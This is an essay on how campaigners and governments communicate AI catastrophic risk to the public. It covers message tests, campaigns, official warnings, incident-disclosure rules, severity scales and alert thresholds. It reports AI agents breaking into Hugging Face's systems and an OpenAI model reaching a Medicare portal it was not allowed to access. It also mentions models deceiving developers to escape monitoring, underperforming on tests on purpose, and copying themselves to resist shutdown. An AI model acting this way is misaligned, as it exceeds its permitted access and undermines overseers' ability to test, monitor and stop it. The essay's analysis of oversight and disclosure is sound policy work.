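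*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia. Every story about harm from AI raised readers' concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than stories with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction has no individual victim to describe, so a campaign about loss of control could come closest by interviewing people who dealt with a real incident, such as the Hugging Face staff who discovered that AI agents had broken into their systems.

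### Which messages make people willing to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk did worst.

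This method produces a reliable ranking, but it doesn't show how strong any message is. A message could persuade many people to write to Congress and still come last because the other 17 persuaded more. Participants also judged the messages instead of acting on them, and people can be wrong about what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of nearby floods worked better when real advertisements were tested on 350,000 people.

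The results also support warnings about catastrophe more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, and appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted biological attack would be a catastrophe by most definitions. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that world events raised these scores, but the ranking is a reason to begin warnings about catastrophic risk with misuse rather than avoid the subject.

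In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about an AI harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm was the most effective subject. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the subjects with each other and are not percentages of readers who would act. The researchers also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

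Extinction came last in both tests, but a different theme came first in each. Jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one, which also included environmental harm, a theme the American test left out. Neither result is therefore a good reason to build a whole campaign around jobs. How a message is put together may matter as much as its subject. In *UK AI Compass Report*, Stone tested five messages about AI policy in Britain, and the best one named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy.

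### Extinction or harms closer to home?

People who prefer to start with near-term harms think that public anger about them can lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues use the example of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Lawmakers might respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help reduce the risks from more powerful systems. Something similar happened in Britain after 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, after seeing a lot of self-harm material online. The campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

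The paper's other evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, where two of its authors work. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but they ranked AI well below problems such as war and climate change. The foundation then looked for the groups easiest to mobilise, such as educated city-dwellers who use AI heavily and fear for their jobs. Targeting these groups makes sense for advocacy, but a public education campaign also has to reach the people who are hardest to interest.

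Campaigners sometimes cite Seismic for the doubtful claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's 2025 report as evidence that such concern held steady at around 60%. The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same survey question. The claimed fall is therefore weak evidence that warnings of extinction put people off.

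MIRI prefers to state its fears plainly. Soares argued in a 2025 essay that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds embarrassed about the danger invites them to dismiss it. If a campaigner fears extinction but talks only about jobs, her audience may also feel deceived when they discover her real reason.

Extinction messages may score badly because people think extinction is unlikely, rather than because they can't bear to think about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend much more on preventing extinction. But the median American participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the top priority. If the obstacle is that people think extinction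 is unlikely, they may take the danger more seriously when credible insiders say it is likely.

The events of autumn 2026 gave each side some support. Before then, opinion had moved slowly. In Britain, the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for opening with the risk of extinction, because he warned about it and AI then quickly became a higher priority for Americans.

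His warning also had advantages that most campaigns lack. It came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which fits the theory that people respond to dangers they can picture, and many AI company employees had already spoken up. By late July, more than 1,200 of them had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

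Messages about near-term harms were more useful for winning votes. In June 2025, an article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described resistance to AI as scattered and local. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were fighting data centre projects, and the issue helped several candidates win in November. This opposition had not clearly had the hoped-for effect on catastrophic risk, but the politicians who benefited may later support laws that reduce it.

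The best opening message probably depends on the audience. ControlAI has spoken directly about extinction in private meetings with British politicians, and more than a hundred members of Parliament from several parties have publicly backed its call for AI safety measures. A politician in a half-hour meeting can ask how extinction might happen, unlike someone scrolling past an advertisement. Some campaigners have tried to avoid choosing one opening message. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns about jobs, childhood, concentrated power and national security in its preamble. This may attract a broad coalition, but readers may not learn which danger the signatories consider worst.

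An education campaign is less free than an advocacy group to choose the most popular theme. It can't leave out a risk that many researchers take seriously just because messages about jobs get more signatures. But it can use message tests to decide what to explain first and which examples to give.

### What campaigners have tried

Campaign groups usually publish how many people they might have reached, and seldom what those people learned.

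| Campaign | What it wants from its audience | Reported reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Human | Signatures for a global slowdown | Creators with over 300 million subscribers combined | None published |
| ControlAI | Pressure for a ban on superintelligence | Sponsored videos and meetings with politicians | Public support from over 100 British parliamentarians |
| PauseAI | Pressure to halt the most powerful AI | About 300 people at its largest protest, in February 2026 | None measured |
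| Palisade Research | Attention to what AI company staff believe | Interviews with 12 current and former employees | None measured |
| 80,000 Hours videos | Understanding, and interest in working on the problem | Several million views for one film | None measured |
| Kurzgesagt videos | Understanding | A channel with over 20 million subscribers | None measured |

The Center for AI Safety helped to launch Team Human on October 3, 2026. The campaign's figure of 300 million subscribers counts people more than once if they follow several of the creators, and many subscribers never see a given video. The launch announcement did not include the number of people who had signed. The centre also ran a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. One of the organisers said that a room full of people who had never read a safety report "understood exactly what's at stake" after hearing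 the songs, but nobody appears to have tested this. The first-place song was about what humanity loses when machines make art, and only one of the three winning songs was about building something people can no longer control.

Palisade's interviews let viewers hear how seriously AI company staff take the danger. But a viewer who sees twelve worried insiders in a row may assume that nearly all their colleagues agree.

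Other groups work with a presenter whom people already trust. In 2025 ControlAI sponsored "We've Lost Control of AI", an episode of the popular science channel SciShow presented by Hank Green. 80,000 Hours makes its own videos, including a 2025 film about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. A story is easier to follow than a list of risks, but viewers may remember the year in the title as a prediction. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, has also explained superintelligence to a very large general audience.

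Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been a major funder of the Center for AI Safety and 80,000 Hours, and has given grants to Kurzgesagt. A viewer who hears a similar warning from all three therefore isn't hearing three fully independent opinions, though the shared funding doesn't make their videos wrong.

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video makers. They calculated how many minutes people watched for each dollar spent, then adjusted the results using their own judgements of the audience and the message. Watch time is a better measure than views because someone who leaves after ten seconds adds almost nothing to it, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the video or changed their mind.

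Signatures measure support rather than learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported an early count of 50,000 signatures on an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. Some signatories had studied the subject for years, and others may have read one sentence. Comparing petitions with protests can also mislead, because signing takes less effort than travelling to a march, and because a town can reject a building much more easily than a government can halt a worldwide industry. Both differences apply when campaigners focused on near-term harms contrast PauseAI's 300 marchers with a small town in Pennsylvania where a petition against a data centre gained over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

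Campaigners could measure fairly cheaply what people learn from a video. A channel could invite a random half of a group of volunteers to watch it, then test both halves' knowledge a month later. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for its experiments, or roughly $8 each. A campaign that spends millions on videos could afford several such tests before deciding which videos to promote.

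### Paid campaigns on the other side

Opponents of strict regulation have paid for public messages too. In November 2025, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the political group Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign. It promoted AI's benefits and a single national policy in place of separate state laws.

Some of Leading the Future's own election advertisements said little about AI. Those against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, attacked his past work at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. Their designers may have thought that voters would not turn against a candidate for regulating AI. Bores lost his primary, but nobody can say how many votes the advertisements changed, and the result is very weak evidence of what voters learned about AI.

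AI companies also advertise their products, and millions of people use them every day. People who regularly get good advice from a chatbot may find warnings about AI harder to believe, even if no campaign has tried to reassure them.

### Does alarm lead to violence?

On April 10, 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about human extinction from AI. Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. Critics of AI safety groups blamed the groups' rhetoric for the attack.

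PauseAI condemned the attack. The suspect had posted in its public online chat, but the group said he had no role in the organisation. Its rules allow only peaceful, lawful protest. MIRI's leaders also argue that violence against individuals would not work, because other people and companies would keep building AI.

Stop AI, a small protest group, had faced a similar problem in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI said that he had assaulted one of its members, and that it had expelled him and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. An organised group noticed the danger and reported it, which might not have happened if he had been reading warnings alone at home.

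These two cases can't show how often warnings lead to violence, or whether these men would have become violent over something else. But even if only one person in ten million responded violently to a message, ten people would do so in an audience of 100 million. Someone who believes that a few named executives will certainly kill everyone next year may find it easier to justify an attack than someone who has heard that the danger is uncertain and that Congress could reduce it. Campaigners can lower the risk of violence by criticising companies' decisions instead of presenting executives as murderers, and by giving frightened people something lawful to do.

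## What have governments told the public, and what could they do?

By December 2026 Britain's prime minister had warned Parliament that people could lose control of AI, and the US president had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Neither appears to have told households what to do in a major AI incident. Most of what officials publish about AI risk is meant for ministers, regulators or security staff, so everyone else learns about it from the news.

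### Reports, advisories and hearings

The closest thing to a shared official account is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts guided the second edition, according to The Irish Times. The report and its shorter summaries are written for policymakers. It deliberately recommends no policies, which helps governments that disagree about regulation support it, but also means that a lay person could read the whole report and still not know what to do or ask for.

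The UK's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It included some good news, which campaigners often leave out. The time experts needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. But the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

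The institute also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Few readers can picture a doubling time, so a campaign could say that the length had been nearly tripling each year and was now growing more than fivefold.

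Cyber agencies mostly advise organisations, but they sometimes advise families too. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to imitate relatives' voices, and suggested that families agree on a secret word to prove who is calling. This is a good warning because it describes a particular trick and a free defence against it, but it addresses fraud rather than catastrophic risk.

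Hearings put experts' evidence on the public record. In the autumn of 2026, US senators and New York City councillors questioned people who had worked at AI companies. Few voters watch a whole hearing, so most hear only the parts that journalists select.

### Britain's warning

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, warned a parliamentary committee about AI on November 30. He read out a judgement from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham added that he did not want to be alarmist. The government published the letter that afternoon.

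People who read only the press release missed the directors' uncertainty. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* leaves out "highly uncertain" and quotes Burnham saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". ITPro's article also omits the phrase. Including it would have made the warning more accurate and only slightly longer.

Burnham also wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree that governments and the public should be told about the risks, but the release does not explain how the public would be told. The release also reports a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said AI tools seemed to have helped the attackers, though the investigation was not finished. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.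 Without the numbers, it is unclear whether there were hundreds of attacks or only a few.

In October, the government had begun to prepare for more serious incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control as a possible danger to hospitals and utilities, and warns that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The AI minister called for a "whole-society approach" to resilience, but the release describes work only for officials, companies and technical experts, not for the general public.

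### The American position

On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also argued that limits on AI would help China, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Amodei and other AI executives would answer that people should take their warnings seriously because the regulation they call for could hurt their own companies.

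Trump was less absolute when he spoke by phone to a conference that day. He repeated that the whole thing was a hoax but added that "we have to be a little bit careful", as CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports. The next day Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the president meant that people were not all going to be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

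Johnson's version is much easier to defend, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction also thinks that humanity will probably survive. The president's word, "hoax", means a deliberate deception, and there is little evidence that most people who warn about AI are lying. Someone who heard only that word would learn nothing about how likely the danger is or why researchers disagree.

The administration's actions suggest more concern than the posts do. ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. In late September, the White House also announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents, according to RMF24's Polish report *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*.

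On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the risk. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Within about two weeks, Americans had heard both that the danger was a hoax and that six companies had promised to control it.

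The accord could still be useful because journalists and shareholders can hold the companies to it, and a company that dropped its auditor would have to explain why. The public would benefit much more if the companies had to publish the auditors' findings. If only a board committee reads them, the accord may reassure people without informing them.

### The mathematicians' letter

Some scientists wanted a national academy to warn the public. Forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent its president an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* on September 16. They wrote that they had no significant involvement with AI companies. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but did not qualify to sign it because he had worked with the industry.

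Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how quickly AI is improving. The signatories wanted to answer people who dismiss warnings about AI as company hype. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, the letter came soon after an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The signatories judged it "highly likely" that AI was comparably strong in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. They asked the Royal Society to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency.

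Their evidence is strongest on mathematics, where they know the field and have nothing to sell. The inference from mathematics to biological weapons is weaker. A computer can check many mathematical proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to produce them, but someone who builds a weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill.

The letter soon had almost 200 signatories, but the Royal Society does not appear to have answered it publicly. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Society and three other academies had already called for systems to address both immediate harms and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". This fell far short of declaring an emergency. An academy has many members who disagree, and would need stronger evidence than progress in mathematics to speak for all of them.

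### What AI literacy laws cover

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act defines literacy to include awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause, but Article 4 does not require organisations to educate the public.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, loosened this duty. The European Commission had originally proposed that the EU and national governments encourage AI training instead of requiring companies to provide it.

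Even the original duty barely covered catastrophic risk. It applied to people who operate AI at work, and their training was supposed to suit their jobs. A bank could teach its staff to spot biased credit decisions and never mention pathogens or loss of control. Pensioners, schoolchildren and anyone else who did not use AI for an employer had no right to training.

American policy has a similar gap. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to promote AI education in schools, mainly so that young people would learn to use the technology and find work. Either programme could include a short lesson on what researchers fear and why they disagree. Teachers would need material from a source other than an AI company.

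### The Medicare portal and the rules on disclosure

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI first told the Australian government on September 10, at least 72 days later, and the public found out after that. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its own systems within five days of its start. It could act quickly because it found the intruders itself, whereas the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

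There can be good reasons to delay disclosure. Security researchers often give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a weakness before they publish it, so that criminals can't exploit it in the meantime. This justifies telling the public later, but the owner of the affected system needs to know at once, because nobody else can repair it. It also matters when OpenAI discovered the access, because most legal deadlines run from discovery, and a company that monitors its models badly may discover very little.

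| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI | 72 hours | A yearly report from a state office |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | No automatic release |
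| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services and some of their suppliers | 24 hours for a first notice | No automatic release |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on the stock market | 4 business days after deciding that a cyber incident is material | A public filing |

Only the last of these rules makes companies tell the public promptly, and its purpose is to protect investors. The AI laws require companies to report incidents to officials, who may publish a summary a year later with the names removed. The summary can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it comes too late to help people protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

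The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare access might not have met either test. In a column in The Progressive, a student complains that California waits 15 days to hear about catastrophes, but overlooks the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The student's more serious complaint is that officials who receive a report have no power to shut the system down.

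Air accident investigators offer a better model for public notices. The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days of a serious crash. The preliminary report gives the basic facts and leaves the cause for the final report, which may take a year or more. An AI law could require a company to tell the owner of an affected system within a day and a regulator within three days. It could also let the regulator publish the basic facts within 30 days. METR has also called for early publication of this kind.

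The most likely failure is that companies would look less hard for incidents they had to make public. A regulator could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself. Near misses may need gentler treatment. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and often avoid a penalty by doing so. Investigators learn more as a result, though passengers never find out who made the mistake.

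### Would a severity scale help?

After an incident, most people want to know how bad it was. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates nuclear accidents from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island in 1979 was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. Raters consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. The last criterion lets them rate a near miss in which nobody was hurt.

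A scale for AI incidents could use similar tests. Nobody is known to have died in the Hugging Face attack, but several of OpenAI's safeguards failed. Raters might give the attack a low score for harm and a medium score for failed safeguards. The public would learn more from those scores than from the phrase "rogue AI attack", and could compare them with the scores for the next incident.

INES also has a weakness that an AI scale would inherit. Each country rates its own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima as a 4 and took a month to raise it to a 7. If AI companies rated their own incidents, the public would have good reason to distrust low scores. An independent body could rate the incidents instead and mark early scores as provisional.

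The Torino scale gives asteroids that might hit the Earth a rating from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3%. Further observations reduced the rating to 0 within days. Astronomers had said this would probably happen, so the change looked like progress rather than a false alarm.

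Astronomers can work out an asteroid's path from its past positions, but a panel that rated superintelligence on the Torino scale, which is used for asteroid threats, would have to guess both the probability and the consequences. Governments could reasonably adopt a scale for AI incidents that have already happened, but a scale for future catastrophes would reduce experts' disagreement to a single official number.

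### Alerts tied to test results

Governments could instead say in advance which test results would lead them to warn the public. The US Geological Survey does something similar for volcanoes, with four alert levels based on what scientists observe. A government might promise to notify the public if two independent evaluators found that an AI model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running after staff tried to stop it. The notice would include the model's name, what the company had to do, and which later test result would end the alert. The old American colour-coded terrorism alert system lacked published criteria like these.

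The main advantage is that ministers would find it harder to hide a bad result or exaggerate a minor one. But the alert would be only as reliable as the tests. A model might do badly on purpose, or a company might refuse to give testers access. New models can also be too capable for a test to measure, as happened with METR's time-horizon tests. Officials would need to revise the criteria regularly, and companies would lobby to weaken them each time.

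People might also treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety. In 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told residents the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. Less than a week later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said relatives had stayed indoors because of the official's reassurance. A notice that no AI model had crossed a threshold should therefore list the dangers the tests could not detect.

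### Advice for every household

In November 2024 Sweden began sending about 5 million households a new edition of *In Case of Crisis or War*. It covers water, food, heating, cash, shelters and where to find reliable information. The advice works for many kinds of emergency, so the authorities do not have to predict which one will come. A government could add a page at little cost, saying that an AI-assisted attack might interrupt power, payments or phone networks and that the same supplies would help.

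The Swedish brochure also tells people in advance that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it, and that any message telling them to stop resisting is false. Similar promises from other governments could be especially useful as AI voice cloning improves. For example, a tax office could announce that it will never ask anyone to move money to a "safe account". People who knew this could reject a fake call even if the voice was perfect.

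Many people will lose a brochure or never open it, and the authorities would have to test whether anyone remembered the advice a year later. A brochure would offer no protection from loss of control over a superintelligence, and the government should say so in the text. If the government described the household steps as help with power cuts and fraud, it would avoid the ridicule that met *Protect and Survive*.

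### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts with different views, question them, discuss the subject over several weekends and vote on recommendations. An assembly suits AI risk better than a short advertisement because members have time to ask why researchers disagree.

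Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 is the best-known success. Its 99 ordinary members recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. Opinion was already changing, so the assembly may not have caused that result, but it showed politicians that ordinary people could support reform after hearing both sides. Belgium tried a version for AI in 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents discussed what the EU should do about the technology and presented their recommendations to the government.

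Few people outside Belgium heard of them. An assembly educates its members thoroughly but usually teaches other people little unless broadcasters cover it or a public vote follows. Governments can also ignore the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter" and then dropped or weakened many of them. The choice of experts also matters, because an AI assembly that heard only from companies and safety campaigners would leave out sceptics who doubt that the catastrophic risk is real.

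### The dangers of official messages

Citizens may judge a government's warning by their opinion of the politician who gives it. Guy Grossman and colleagues (2020) used phone location data to study how Americans responded when state governors urged them to stay home during the COVID-19 pandemic. People in Democratic-leaning counties reduced their movements more than those in Republican-leaning counties.

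AI could divide people in the same way. Trump accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*, although most of his voters also saw a risk to humanity. Politicians in both parties have supported an AI Kill Switch Act, which CBN describes as requiring that people be able to turn off all AI models.

A messenger outside party politics might help. King Charles warned technology executives of AI's "existential dangers" at a conference in Scotland on September 17, according to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI*. It would be hard to accuse him of seeking votes, but he has no expertise in AI, and he would lose the neutrality that makes him useful if he took sides on regulation. Scientists at a public institute would usually be better placed to explain the evidence, as long as ministers could not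 edit their conclusions.

Secrecy is a more serious danger, because governments can learn things about AI models that companies want to keep private. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing for more than two days, and made a brief announcement only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders, but an AI model that misbehaves inside a company may leave no trace that outsiders can see, so a government could hide an AI incident for much longer. In the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), Britain's foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing. Voters would gain little from this access unless governments told them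 what they learned.

AI companies can influence official messages through money or because they know the most about the technology. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before his warning, and his office said that his view drew partly on conversations with the heads of AI companies. He could hardly have avoided asking them, and publishing the institute's letter showed people that public scientists were also worried. Trump has a financial interest in the industry. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* notes that his 2026 disclosures show he bought millions of dollars of shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. This doesn't prove that the shares shaped his opinion, but an official campaign that played down the risk would be less credible if its leader owned them.

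Critics of calls for regulation say that large AI companies want expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Bengio replied that a slowdown would cost the leading companies money, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's account of a Guardian interview. He has interests of his own, since Canada and Germany have announced up to C$300 million for his non-profit, LawZero, which is developing AI to detect harmful behaviour by other AI. An official campaign that quoted him should mention this funding, just as it should mention the shares held by any company scientist it quoted.

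Research on disasters suggests that frank warnings rarely cause the panic that officials often fear, but careless advice can cause shortages. In March 2012, when British tanker drivers were threatening to strike, the minister Francis Maude suggested that motorists keep a jerrycan of petrol in the garage. Motorists queued for fuel and some stations ran out, although no strike had begun. A government that told people to withdraw cash because AI might attack the banks could cause a similar rush. Recommending a small reserve in an ordinary month would be safer, because a few million people could each withdraw a little without noticeable effect.
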